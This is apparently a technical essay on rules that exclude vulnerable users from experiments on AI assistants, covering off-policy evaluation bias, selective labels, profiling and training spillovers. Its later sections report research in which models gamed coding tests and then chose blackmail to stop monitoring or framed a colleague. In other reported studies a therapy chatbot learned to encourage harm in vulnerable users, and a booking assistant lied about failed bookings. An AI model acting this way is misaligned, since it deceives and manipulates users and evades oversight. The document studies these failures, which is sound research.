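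An eligibility rule for experiments doesn't have to be this cautious, because a false alarm means losing only a few trials. If someone writes that they are 13, the assistant can stop experimenting on them immediately, even though they may be a novelist writing as a character. The threshold for exclusion should therefore be much lower than the threshold for moving them to the teen version of ChatGPT. A developer that reused the teen version's age label would needlessly accept the same delays and miss the same minors.

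The threshold for a crisis detector can also be set to suit its use. It has to be high for alerting a parent, but a rule that decides which conversations are eligible for exploration could exclude a conversation at the slightest sign of distress.

### Vulnerability that leaves no sign

Some people are vulnerable in ways that neither their messages nor their accounts reveal. A man who takes medication for diabetes may ask how to fast for three days without mentioning the medication. Because of such hidden facts, o3's safety ratings in the study by Kempermann and colleagues fell from 5 to 3 when it was given the profiles of highly vulnerable users.

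In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues tested whether people mention the facts that matter when they ask for advice. For each theme, they asked 100 regular users of language models to rank 14 facts about a person, such as income and debt, by how likely they would be to include each in a request for advice. Ten professionals ranked the same facts by their relevance to safe advice. The researchers then added the top one, three or five facts to each question, collected new answers, and had o3 rate the answers with and without the full profile.

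This helped only slightly. For highly vulnerable users, the rating with the full profile rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating without the profile. It made no significant difference whose ranking determined the facts. The two lists of top five facts had an average of 4.5 in common on health themes and 3.75 on financial themes. People seem willing to disclose most of what professionals consider important, but the profiles of highly vulnerable users described several problems at once, and five facts did not cover them all.

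These results rely on what people said they would disclose, which may differ from what they type when they are worried about money. Each theme also had only three profiles per level of vulnerability. And o3, as the judge, may find more danger than a doctor would after reading a list of someone's troubles. That can't be the whole explanation, since ratings for users with low vulnerability didn't fall when o3 was given their profiles. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's comparison, which also used a model as the judge, had similar results.

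A better classifier can't solve this problem, because the missing facts aren't in the context x. Suppose that 100,000 of a million users are vulnerable and that 40% of these give no sign of it. A classifier that recognised every visible sign would still leave those 40,000 eligible for exploration. If each sent one request and the exploration rate were 2%, an average of 800 of them would get an exploratory response.

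A developer could instead judge the stakes of a request by the most vulnerable person who might plausibly send it. Questions about fasting would then be ineligible for exploration whoever asks them, since some people who ask will have diabetes or an eating disorder, while requests for a birthday poem would stay eligible. The rule would exclude many healthy adults, but it would protect a user with diabetes without requiring the assistant to know about the illness.

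### The privacy cost of profiling

Every other way of improving the eligibility rule requires the assistant to know more about its users. Age prediction needs records of when people are active and what they talk about. Safety summaries record some of the most private things a person can write. About 21 of every 22 people flagged for suicidal thoughts by the detector described above would not have expressed any. If the developer stored the flags and the list leaked, an insurer or employer who saw it would have no way of knowing that most of the flags were wrong.

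The data can also serve other purposes. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* describes age prediction as collecting ever more data about how people use ChatGPT, ostensibly to protect young people but also to improve the model. OpenAI says deploying age prediction helps it learn which signals improve accuracy.

Adults whose accounts offer age verification can use it to avoid age prediction, but they have to show Persona their face or an ID. OpenAI says that Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age prediction. This reduces the risk, but one user quoted by TechRadar threatened to delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie.

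Profiling people to protect them from experiments is harder to justify than profiling them to protect them from a danger that exists anyway. A person thinking of suicide is at risk whether or not the assistant runs experiments, and a system that detects this may save their life. The risk from an exploratory response exists only because the developer chose to run the trial, and the developer can reduce it by running fewer trials, without collecting more information about users.

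This objection is weaker when the assistant already computes the signals for another purpose. If a router has just classified a message as sensitive, using that result to cancel a trial reveals nothing new about the user. The rule needs only a yes or no when the assistant is about to explore, and the developer can discard the answer afterwards. If only the 2% of requests drawn for exploration are checked, the other 98% get no extra check. A lasting profile built solely to determine eligibility would be much harder to defend, particularly if it recorded people's illnesses or debts.

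A developer could also avoid most of the profiling by experimenting only on adults who have confirmed their age and agreed to take part, rather than searching everyone's conversations for signs of youth or distress. It would still need to check these volunteers' messages for signs of crisis, but not other users' messages.

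## What can no longer be learned once these conversations are excluded?

When an eligibility rule keeps a conversation on the baseline policy, it protects the user from the risk of a new response, but the developer never finds out how that response would have worked. The usual method of evaluating a new policy from old logs then gives wrong results where these data are missing, without any warning.

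### The bias from untried responses

That method is inverse propensity scoring, used earlier for the wine-stained jumper. It divides each logged reward by the response's propensity, the probability that the old policy gave that response. A response with a propensity of 2% counts 50 times and one with 0.2% counts 500 times, so each gets the weight it would have if the new policy always gave it. A response with a propensity of zero never appears in the logs, so it adds nothing to the sum, however good or bad it is.

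Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, proved that the resulting error is

bias = −E[Σ π(a|x) · δ(x, a)]

where the sum runs over the responses that the old policy never gave in context x, δ(x, a) is the average reward that response a would earn there, and E is the average over all contexts. The estimate leaves out exactly the reward that the new policy would earn from untried responses. More data of the same kind doesn't reduce this error.

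Inverse propensity scoring in effect gives every untried response a reward of 0. If rewards run from 0 to 1, that is the worst possible score, so the estimate is cautious. But if a developer records only penalties, from −1 for a serious harm to 0 for none, then 0 is the best possible score and every untried response looks perfectly safe. When Sachdeva and colleagues shifted the range of rewards in one experiment from 0 to 1 down to −1 to 0, the method learned much worse policies.

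Training can make the problem worse because it favors the policy with the highest estimated reward. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example with rewards between −1 and 0, in which a good policy earns −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. If the bad policy gives untried responses 60% of the time, and each would earn −1, those responses account for −0.6 of its reward. The estimate omits them, so the bad policy also appears to earn −0.1. Training may then select the bad policy, even with unlimited data.

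### A range instead of an estimate

A developer who doesn't want to guess the missing rewards can still calculate the best and worst cases. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the eligibility rule excludes 10% of requests. On the other 90%, the baseline earns 0.70 and the new policy 0.72. On the excluded 10%, the baseline earns 0.60, and the new policy would earn some unknown amount v. The overall values are

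baseline: 0.9 · 0.70 + 0.1 · 0.60 = 0.690

new policy: 0.9 · 0.72 + 0.1 · v = 0.648 + 0.1 · v.

Since v could be anything from 0 to 1, the new policy's average reward lies between 0.648 and 0.748. The new policy is better overall only if v is above 0.42, so the developer can't tell whether replacing the baseline everywhere would raise or lower the average reward. Another ten million conversations would make the estimate of 0.72 more precise but wouldn't narrow the range.

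The width of the range is the excluded share times the width of the reward scale, so a rule that excludes fewer requests leaves less uncertainty about the average. With these numbers, the new policy is certain to be better overall if the rule excludes less than about 3% of requests. If it excludes 1%, the average reward is 0.699 for the baseline and at least 0.713 for the new policy.

However, that minimum of 0.713 is the new policy's average if it earns nothing in any excluded conversation. A narrow exclusion therefore shows which version is better on average but leaves the developer just as ignorant about the people it excludes. A developer who gives everyone the new version because it is better overall could be giving people in crisis a much worse model.

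### Restricting the actions, guessing the rewards, or restricting the policy

Sachdeva and colleagues compared three remedies for deficient support on two datasets. In the first, the system picked one of ten labels for a small photograph and learned only whether it was right. The second was credit-card data, with some columns serving as the rewards for eight possible actions. To create gaps in support, they removed every action that the logging policy would have chosen less than 1% of the time.

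The most direct remedy is to forbid the new policy from taking any untried action. An assistant would then use the new policy on eligible requests and keep the baseline on the rest. In the example, the combined value is 0.9 · 0.72 + 0.1 · 0.60 = 0.708, which is certainly better than 0.690 and requires no assumption about the missing rewards. However, the assistant can never find a better response for the excluded 10%.

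In the experiments, restricting the actions performed poorly and benefited least from additional data. Sachdeva and colleagues suspect that the restriction often removed the best actions. It also takes a lot of computation, because the system must work out for each request which actions all the earlier logging policies could have taken. An assistant could avoid most of that computation by never changing its eligibility rule, but a developer will want to improve the rule.

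Another remedy is to fill the gaps with estimated rewards. A cautious developer can enter the lowest possible reward for every untried response, or use a regression model to predict the missing rewards from the observed ones. If the model predicts that the gain of 0.02 also applies to the excluded requests, the estimate of v is 0.62 and the estimate of the new policy's overall value is 0.710. But if the true v is 0.40, the overall value is 0.688, and the developer has replaced the baseline with a slightly worse policy.

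Predicting rewards usually worked better than assuming the worst, and a method that combined predictions with propensity weighting was among the best on both datasets. But all the methods that relied on predictions got substantially worse when Sachdeva and colleagues trained the regression on fewer of the available features. This is a serious weakness for an assistant, because the fact that makes an answer dangerous, such as a user's diabetes medication, is often missing from the conversation.

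The logging policy left gaps that were easier to fill than those an eligibility rule creates, because it avoided different actions in different contexts. A model could often learn about an action from similar cases where the system had tried it. An eligibility rule excludes whole kinds of conversation from exploration, so the model would have to predict how a new reply affects a suicidal person from how it affected people with questions about spreadsheets.

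The remedy that Sachdeva and colleagues recommend is to consider only policies that rarely give untried responses. They call the average probability of an untried response the support divergence, D, and require it to be at most some limit κ. It is easy to estimate because, on average,

D = 1 − (1/n) Σ π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / pᵢ

where n is the number of logged conversations and pᵢ is the propensity of the logged response in conversation i.

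In the example, suppose the new policy never gives the baseline's responses. Its weights then average 1 on eligible requests and are all 0 on excluded ones. The overall average is 0.9, so D is 0.1. The calculation needs only the logged propensities, not a model of the rewards.

This approach did well on both datasets and was unaffected by a poor regression model, since it doesn't use one. On the credit-card data, it learned a policy that earned 0.793 when no actions were missing and 0.759 when 80% were.

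However, a limit on D has the same weakness as a single budget for losses in protecting excluded conversations, because D is an average over everyone. With κ = 0.1, the new policy could give an untried response in every excluded conversation. With κ = 0.01, it could still do so in one in ten of them. The excluded group would again need a separate limit.

Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, argue that logged data alone generally can't remove the bias when the gap in the log's coverage is large. Their algorithms therefore explore the actions that the log doesn't cover, and save trials by not exploring where the old data are already good enough. For an assistant, this would concentrate the new trials on the excluded conversations, which are the ones that the eligibility rule protects.

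Their assumptions could also hide the gap in evidence. In their model, the reward of each action is a linear function of the context, and that function is the same in every context. Enough data about a response from recipe requests would then count as knowledge of how it works in a crisis, and the algorithm would treat further evidence as unnecessary.

### What a sharp threshold reveals

Suppose an eligibility rule excludes every request with a risk score of 0.5 or more from exploration. Requests that score 0.49 and 0.51 are probably much alike, so the results of exploratory responses just below the threshold are good evidence about requests just above it.

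Narita, Okumura and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a general method in *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies*. For each case, they average the probability of an action over a small neighbourhood of similar cases. If an assistant explores on 2% of requests below the threshold and on none above it, the average for a request exactly on the threshold is about 1%. Because this average is above zero, the data contain information about exploratory responses at the threshold. The method assumes that the average reward changes smoothly from one case to the next.

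If a safety router sends messages that score above some threshold to a different model, a developer can compare messages just above the threshold with those just below it. The developer could then learn which model does better with borderline signs of distress, without running a randomised experiment on anyone.

Narita and colleagues applied their method to Mercari, an online marketplace that offered coupons to the 80% of new customers whom a model expected to respond best. A simple comparison suggested that customers with a coupon spent less than those without one. Near the cutoff for receiving a coupon, they estimated that the coupon increased spending by between 35% and 92% of the average, depending on how wide a range around the cutoff they used.

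These estimates used only a small part of the data. The narrowest neighbourhood contained 2,758 of 89,486 customers, and its estimate of 35% had a standard error of 59 percentage points, so the true value could easily be zero. The widest contained 9,602 customers and gave an estimate of 72%, with a standard error of 21 points. A wider neighbourhood gives a more precise estimate, but the customers in it are less alike.

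To draw conclusions about customers far from the threshold, Narita and colleagues had to assume that the difference between two actions is the same for everyone. Their simulations built in this assumption, so the good results don't test it. Without the assumption, the method measures the effect only for cases at the threshold.

For an assistant, the assumption is implausible. Suppose a more cheerful style of reply raises the average reward by 0.03 for requests with a risk score of 0.1, by 0.02 at 0.3, and not at all just below 0.5. The trend suggests that cheerfulness does harm at higher scores, but it can't show how much at 0.95, where someone has written a goodbye letter. The trend is least informative about the clearest emergencies because their scores are furthest from the threshold.

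Even near the threshold, requests with similar scores may not be similar. A message about an emergency exit and a vaguely worded message about an overdose might both score 0.5 because the classifier overestimates the first and underestimates the second. A response that is harmless in the first case and dangerous in the second could then have an average effect close to zero at 0.5.

A developer could raise the threshold in small steps, to 0.55 and then to 0.6, checking the results near the boundary each time. This would provide evidence about more serious requests and let the developer stop at the first bad sign. But each step would bring people the original rule was meant to protect into trials, and if the reward doesn't measure the harm, the developer won't see it in the results.

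### Selective labels

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues described a closely related problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using the example of bail. A court can observe whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that detention hides the outcomes that risk-assessment tools are supposed to predict. The released defendants also aren't a random sample, because judges chose them for seeming safer.

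The problem also affects attempts to evaluate AI systems. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, asks how to evaluate unproven systems in areas where people currently trust only humans to decide, when the available data come from the process those systems are meant to improve.

An excluded conversation still produces a reward for the baseline's answer, so an assistant's developer can see that the baseline earns 0.60 in these conversations, but not what other answers would have earned. In this respect the developer is better off than a court, which observes no outcome when a judge detains someone.

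If the exclusion rule runs on logged text, the developer also knows exactly why each conversation was excluded. Judges, however, may react to things that no dataset contains, such as how a defendant behaves in court. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives a range of possible values instead of a single estimate for cases where decision-makers know more than the record shows, similar to the range of 0.648 to 0.748 above.

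*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) reports that standard corrections for selection bias often fail even when every relevant fact about each case is recorded. These corrections give more weight to the kinds of case that are rare in the sample, so they can't make up for a kind of conversation that the rule excludes entirely, because the sample contains none to reweight.

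Lakkaraju and colleagues used differences between judges to avoid guessing most of the missing outcomes. Suppose similar cases go to a lenient judge, who releases 90% of defendants, and a strict one, who releases 70%. An analyst can start with the defendants the lenient judge released and use an algorithm to select which of them to detain, until 70% of the original group remain free. The outcomes for everyone still free are known, so the analyst can compare them with the outcomes for the defendants the strict judge released.

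A developer with several eligibility rules, some stricter than others, could make a similar comparison. If one version of the assistant excludes 5% of requests from exploration and another excludes 12%, the developer can use the more permissive version to learn how new responses work on many of the requests that only the stricter one excludes. But no such comparison can provide evidence about explicit suicidal messages if every version excludes them.

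### How a cautious rule gets stuck

Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, studied what happens when a system's own decisions determine which outcomes it keeps learning from. In their main example, a new bank knows applicants' credit scores but not how likely people with each score are to repay. It makes a profit if at least 70% of its loans are repaid. It starts by lending only to applicants above a certain score, trains a model on whether they repay, and uses the model to decide who gets a loan.

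When a simulated bank started with a score threshold of 650 or higher, its decisions were essentially useless, however much data it collected. Each bank had 10,000 applicants, so a small sample didn't cause the failure. The model had data only on people with high scores and predicted badly for everyone else. Banks that started with a lower threshold could reach nearly optimal decisions.

Kilbertus and colleagues also proved that repeated retraining may not help. If the initial rule is stricter than the best one, and each update keeps rejecting everyone the previous rule rejected, the system never reaches the best rule. Many learning algorithms behave this way when they make no errors on their training data, because they change only in response to errors. For example, a bank that never lends to people with a score of 600 never finds out whether rejecting them was a mistake, so it has no errors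 to learn from.

Kilbertus and colleagues propose an "exploring policy", which gives every kind of applicant some chance of a loan. The chance can be small, and it doesn't have to be random, since the bank could approve every hundredth applicant it would otherwise reject. In an experiment with data on criminal offenders from Florida, a fixed threshold did slightly better at first, but the exploring policies soon overtook it. After about 100 of the 200 rounds, their total benefit was also higher, even with the losses from exploring included. The researchers point out that selective labels had probably affected this data too.

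If an eligibility rule sets the exploration rate to zero for some conversations, the developer cannot learn from outcomes whether a different reply would work better in them. The baseline's 0.60 might be the best that any model could do, or a slightly different reply might earn 0.75, and the developer could not find out which, however many more conversations used the baseline. Faults can still be found in other ways. If clinicians read the baseline's answers and find one, the developer can correct it without a trial.

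A few trials could reduce the uncertainty considerably. Suppose the developer tried the new policy in 100 excluded conversations and the average reward was 0.60. If each reward is 0 or 1, the 95% confidence interval for v is roughly 0.50 to 0.70. The new policy's overall value would then lie between 0.698 and 0.718, above the baseline's 0.690. Under the graded rule described at the beginning, 50,000 high-stakes requests would provide that many trials.

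This is the best argument against setting the exploration rate to exactly zero, but it holds only when the reward measures what matters. In the blood-clot example, 100 more ratings would have made the developer more confident in the wrong answer. A small trial is also likely to miss rare disasters. If the new response gravely harms one user in 1,000, there is a 90% chance that none of the 100 users suffers that harm. Kilbertus and colleagues themselves call it unethical to release defendants by a coin flip, and they leave open how to explore ethically in criminal justice.

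### Trials limited to available moments

Health researchers already run trials that deliberately exclude certain moments. In a micro-randomised trial, an app repeatedly randomises whether each participant gets a prompt. HeartSteps, an app that encourages people to walk more, could send a suggestion up to five times a day. It sent nothing when the researchers classed a participant as unavailable, for example because they were driving.

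Such a trial estimates

effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | available]

where Y(1) is the outcome after a prompt, such as the number of steps in the next half hour, and Y(0) is the outcome without one. The trial defines the effect only for moments when the person is available. It doesn't estimate what a suggestion would do to someone at the wheel, and nobody needs to know, because the finished app won't send one then either.

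An assistant's developer could likewise define the effect of a new response as its effect in eligible conversations. The result is then unbiased for those conversations, and it is the result the developer needs as long as the new policy is used only there. But a walking app can stay silent while someone is driving, whereas an assistant still has to answer the person in crisis, and the narrower definition doesn't help the developer improve that answer.

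The definition also ties each result to a particular eligibility rule. If a new response gains 0.02 under a strict rule and 0.01 under a looser one, the gain may be smaller because the looser rule let in conversations where the response works less well, not because the response got worse.

A response can also change whether the rest of the conversation is eligible. Suppose 1,000 people receive a reply from the baseline policy and 1,000 receive one from a new policy. Ten people in the baseline group and 30 in the new group then write something that shows they are in crisis, so the rule excludes the rest of their conversations. Among the conversations that remain eligible, 70% of users give the baseline a thumbs-up and 72% give the new policy one. The new policy looks better on the eligible data alone, although it tripled the number of people who showed they were in crisis.

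The new policy would still score higher if the developer counted the lost conversations as failures, with about 698 satisfied users against 693 for the baseline. The developer has to compare how many conversations became ineligible in each group. A difference of 10 against 30 in groups of this size is unlikely to be due to chance, and it is one of the few signs of serious harm that a system can get from conversations it excludes.

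### The blind spot that feeds itself

All of this assumes that the excluded conversations are the high-stakes ones. But a classifier decides which conversations to exclude, and the high-stakes requests it misses enter the data as low-stakes cases.

In the earlier example with a million requests, 570 of the 19,380 trials that remained with the best probe were on high-stakes requests the probe had missed. Suppose the new policy scores 0.72 on the low-stakes requests, against 0.70 for the baseline, but only 0.40 on the missed high-stakes ones, against 0.60 for the baseline. The overall average is then about 0.71 for the new policy and just under 0.70 for the baseline. The developer concludes that the new policy is slightly better on low-stakes requests, and can't identify the 570 high-stakes trials because the log doesn't label them.

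The errors can grow if the developer also uses these data to train the next classifier. The developer might label every eligible conversation as low-stakes because the assistant already handled it that way. Hospital data have a similar flaw when untested patients are recorded as healthy. In the example, the 57% of high-stakes requests that the probe missed would carry the wrong label, and the next classifier would learn to miss similar requests. If each new classifier caught only 80% of what the previous one caught, the share of high-stakes requests caught would fall from 43% to 34% and then to 28%. Each version might still look accurate when measured against its own labels.

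*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a simple example of how far wrong such retraining can go. A lender faces two types of applicant, making up 90% and 10% of the population, and every applicant would repay. The lender's model has a single setting, between 0 and some maximum B. A higher setting raises the predicted chance of repayment for the smaller group and lowers it for the larger one. With complete data, the best setting is 0, which predicts a 50% chance of repayment for everyone.

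At any setting above 0, the lender accepts only the smaller group. It sees that all of them repay, and retraining moves the setting to B. If B is 5, the model gives the other 90% of people less than a 1% chance of repaying, although all of them would. The lender never discovers this error because it never lends to them. The case is deliberately extreme, but the error is as large as the model allows, and it arises even though the applicants don't change.

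Real users change how they write in response to the assistant. Someone who dislikes the careful answers that follow any mention of suicide may learn to leave out the words that trigger those answers. Their conversations then look low-stakes and become eligible for experiments, and the classifier's training data contain fewer examples of how people in distress write.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose retraining on the worst case consistent with what the developer knows about the missing outcomes. They prove a bound on how far the result of one round of this retraining can be from the result with complete data. For a common type of model, the bound is proportional to the share of missing cases times the average uncertainty about each. In their lending experiments, the method performed nearly as well as a system with access to every outcome. The guarantee depends on having correct limits for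 the missing outcomes, which are 0 and 1 if the developer knows nothing about them.

Medicine has a similar limit, since treatment decisions can leave a patient's outcome permanently unknown. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a case study on predicting neurological recovery, warns that evaluating a model only on patients with known outcomes isn't enough. It therefore assesses the uncertain cases separately, using experts' guesses about what would have happened.

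Part of the blind spot is easier to remove for an assistant than for a lender. Nobody can tell from an application whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, but a careful reader can often tell from a conversation whether the stakes were high. If reviewers label a random sample of all conversations, both eligible and excluded, without seeing the classifier's decision, the high-stakes conversations it missed no longer enter the training data as low-stakes cases. The labels would show which conversations should be excluded, but not how a new response would have worked in them.

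## Does the restriction protect the people it excludes?

An eligibility rule keeps untried responses away from people in crisis, but developers run trials to change the assistant. If one model serves everyone, an update based on trials in conversations about recipes and birthday poems also changes how the assistant answers people in crisis. The exploration rate in their conversations stays at zero, but the baseline policy that answers them has changed.

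Trials on low-stakes requests can also change how a language model answers people in crisis, because the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, produce all of its responses. Suppose a single number c controls how cheerful a model is. The probability of a cheerful reply is σ(c) for a recipe request and σ(c − 3) for a crisis message, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At c = 0, 50% of recipe replies and 5% of crisis replies are cheerful. Recipe users like cheerfulness, so training raises c to 2, which increases those shares to 88% and 27%, although nobody in crisis took part in a trial.

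A real model has billions of weights and can learn to use a cheerful tone for recipes and a serious one for suicide. Only experiments can show how much carries over in practice.

### How habits spread from harmless tasks

Researchers have mostly studied the spread of bad habits. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning (further training) a model on one narrow task. The task is often bad in itself, such as writing insecure code without telling the user. But *School of Reward Hacks* (2025) reported broader misbehaviour after training on harmless tricks that earn a high score without doing the task properly.

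Jose and Stastny (2026) independently tested a similar effect in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems whose tests they had altered to be wrong. The model could pass by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran, and the prompt hinted at such tricks. Jose and Stastny then put the trained models in other situations. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that monitors it, and in another it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Misalignment rose clearly in the runs that learned to cheat, but not in those that never did.

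*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) found that training a model to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing in the training rewarded sycophancy. Training it on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. If gaming spread this way in a commercial assistant, excluding every emotional conversation from trials would not stop the assistant from learning to flatter people in distress.

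But the effect is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two became consistently misaligned, both with more than 200 billion parameters, so the result is less reassuring for large commercial models than for small ones. Misalignment usually appeared after the model had learned most of the task. In 71% of the cases where it occurred, stopping training early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill.

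Early stopping may not always work. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules and found no strong run that learned the narrow task equally well while staying better aligned in general. They also found that a model's internal activations on a question before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. A developer might use this to identify which excluded conversations an update is most likely to change.

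It is also unclear what the tests measure. *Position* (2026), which argues that misalignment research needs stronger evidence, describes fine-tuning on two sets of harmless preferences, one aesthetic and one scatological. After fine-tuning, 5.9% and 4.5% of the coherent answers counted as misaligned, similar to the 4.0% that other researchers had reported for malicious code. Harmless data may do as much damage as malicious data, or the test may pick up any disturbance to a model. Either explanation is a problem for an eligibility rule, which assumes that feedback from low-stakes conversations is safe to learn from.

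All of these are small fine-tuning experiments, and most train a model hard on something much worse than a question about a woollen jumper. They also test for dramatic failures, so a model that became slightly less patient with grieving people would probably pass them all.

### Learning to single out vulnerable users

*School of Reward Hacks* and its successors concern general changes in behaviour. A shared model can also learn to treat some users badly and everyone else well, as Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and others showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

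The researchers trained Llama-3-8B on ratings from simulated users. In the main experiment, it acted as a therapy chatbot, and another language model played users with problems such as gambling, smoking or theft and rated its replies from 1 to 10. The chatbot also saw notes about each user's character. Vulnerable users, whose notes described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, gave high ratings to replies that encouraged what they wanted to do. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot towards the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations and away from the lowest-rated sixteenth.

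Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour only in them. In a variant where half of the users were vulnerable, the notes on vulnerable users differed from the notes on other users only in favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who liked red. Removing a user's illness or age from the context might therefore not prevent targeting if a harmless detail correlates with either.

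In another variant, both groups sent identical first messages, so the chatbot had to infer from the conversation who was vulnerable. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and in 20% of conversations with the other users, who would never have rewarded such replies.

An eligibility rule would help here, because the chatbot learned its behaviour from the ratings of vulnerable users. If the developer left those ratings out, training would no longer reward the chatbot for targeting these users. But the rule has to identify them first. If 2% of users were vulnerable and the rule recognised only half of them, the other half would still make up about 1% of the remaining conversations. Williams and colleagues saw little sign that the targeting weakened as the vulnerable share fell.

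Researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations from the training data in which the chatbot behaved harmfully. This filter resembles an eligibility rule, but it judges the chatbot's replies instead of the stakes of the request. It often reduced harmful behavior, but the therapy chatbot still learned to give harmful replies consistently, even though the only conversations left were borderline ones that the filter considered harmless. In a separate simulation, a booking assistant had learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped lying but discouraged people from booking at all, which is harder to detect.

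Unlike the simulated users in the experiment, real users don't come with notes describing them as gullible, and the researchers wrote the rules that made vulnerable users reward bad advice. They got similar results with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but there seems to be no direct replication by another group. Running the experiment with real people would expose vulnerable users to the kind of trial that eligibility rules are meant to prevent.

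### Live products

Keeping people in crisis out of the A/B test for the April 2025 GPT-4o update would have protected them only until the launch, because a mistake in a shared model can quickly reach everyone who uses it. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

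The ratings came from ChatGPT users in general, so this was not a test of low-stakes feedback. Meta's experiment with heart reactions has the same limitation, but the habit it produced could easily carry over to higher-stakes requests. Han and colleagues found that both models trained to earn hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Users tend to give a heart as they end a conversation, and a question keeps it going. Someone who wants a birthday poem loses little without follow-up questions, but someone who takes diabetes medication and asks how to fast for three days may depend on the assistant asking about medication.

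### Useful habits can spread too

Shared training can also help the people a rule excludes. If recipe users reward an assistant for asking about allergies, it may learn to check for missing facts before it gives advice about medicines. Learning to explain tax forms more clearly could also help it explain test results more clearly. The behaviour that Jose and Stastny measured also depended on the quality of the reward. When they repaired the coding environment so that cheating no longer worked, training in it did not cause the rise in misalignment that came with cheating.

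There is some evidence of broad gains in a live product. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta filtered users' conversations for privacy and safety, then used a selection of them to train the next version for everyone. The share of replies that followed a character's instructions rose from 59.2% to 84.8%, and violations fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. An assistant that follows instructions better should be more useful in many settings, including to a patient who asks for short sentences and no jargon.

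But Nie and colleagues took their main reward from trained annotators because they found users' reactions too noisy, so the gains are not evidence that learning from users' ratings improves a model in this way. Playing a character well is also very different from answering a medical question.

An eligibility rule can even make useful habits less likely to survive. Suppose a clarifying question lowers the average reward by 0.005 in low-stakes conversations, because it mildly annoys people, but raises it by 0.15 in high-stakes ones. If 5% of requests are high-stakes, the overall effect is

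0.95 · (−0.005) + 0.05 · 0.15 = +0.00275.

A developer who trained on everyone's feedback would keep the question. A developer who trained only on eligible conversations would see a loss of 0.005 and train the model to ask it less often, and excluded users would lose the 0.15. This assumes that the model asks equally often in both kinds of conversation and that high-stakes ratings measure the right thing, which they often don't. Leaving out vulnerable users' feedback removes evidence about what they need along with an incentive to manipulate them.

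### Shared, frozen and gated models

A developer can accept these side effects and update one shared model for everyone. It can instead shield excluded users by keeping their conversations on a frozen model, a reviewed version that doesn't change. Or it can test for the side effects by using a gated model, which also serves everyone, and releasing each update only after it passes tests on the excluded kinds of conversation.

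| Design | Safety of excluded users | Quality over time | Misclassified users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | Every update reaches them, with no test on conversations like theirs | Good and bad habits from other conversations both carry over | Missed users also take part in trials |
| Frozen model | Trials can't affect them until the developer replaces the model | Falls behind, and known faults remain until the next review | Missed users get the updated model, and wrongly flagged users get the old one |
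| Gated model | Depends on what the tests cover | Improves with each update that passes | Missed users get a model tested on conversations like theirs |

A shared model is the cheapest design and gives excluded users every general improvement immediately. It also exposes them to whatever behavior other people reward, including through deliberate abuse of the feedback. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) examines how users who can only rate responses could change what a model tells everyone else.

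The frozen model is the only one of these designs that fully blocks the transfer. If OpenAI had kept crisis conversations on an older version in April 2025, the flattering update would not have reached the users OpenAI recognised as in crisis. But a frozen model becomes outdated. It won't have information about a drug recalled last month unless it looks that up, and if clinicians discover that it misses indirect signs of suicide risk, it will keep missing them until the developer corrects it and reviews it again.

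Freezing also makes classification errors do more harm. In the earlier example of a million requests, the low threshold missed 2,500 high-stakes requests, but only 50 of those received an exploratory response. If excluded conversations go to a frozen model, all 2,500 missed requests go to the updated model, with any bad behavior it has learned. The same threshold wrongly excluded 285,000 harmless requests. That hardly mattered when the baseline was the model most people got anyway, but now those requests get an older and probably worse one. The developer would want to raise the threshold so that fewer harmless requests go to the older model, but would then miss more people in crisis.

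The gated design protects misclassified users better because the model that answers them has passed the same tests. If the developer runs the tests before both the A/B test and the launch, this also holds for people in crisis who end up in the trial by mistake.

A gate can fail if its tests miss a problem, though. OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy in GPT-4o, and the company overruled expert testers who felt that the model was "slightly" off. It has since promised to block launches over problems such as deception or personality, even when the A/B results look good. Some tests now involve people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), for example, measured changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour in conversations about health, finance and public policy.

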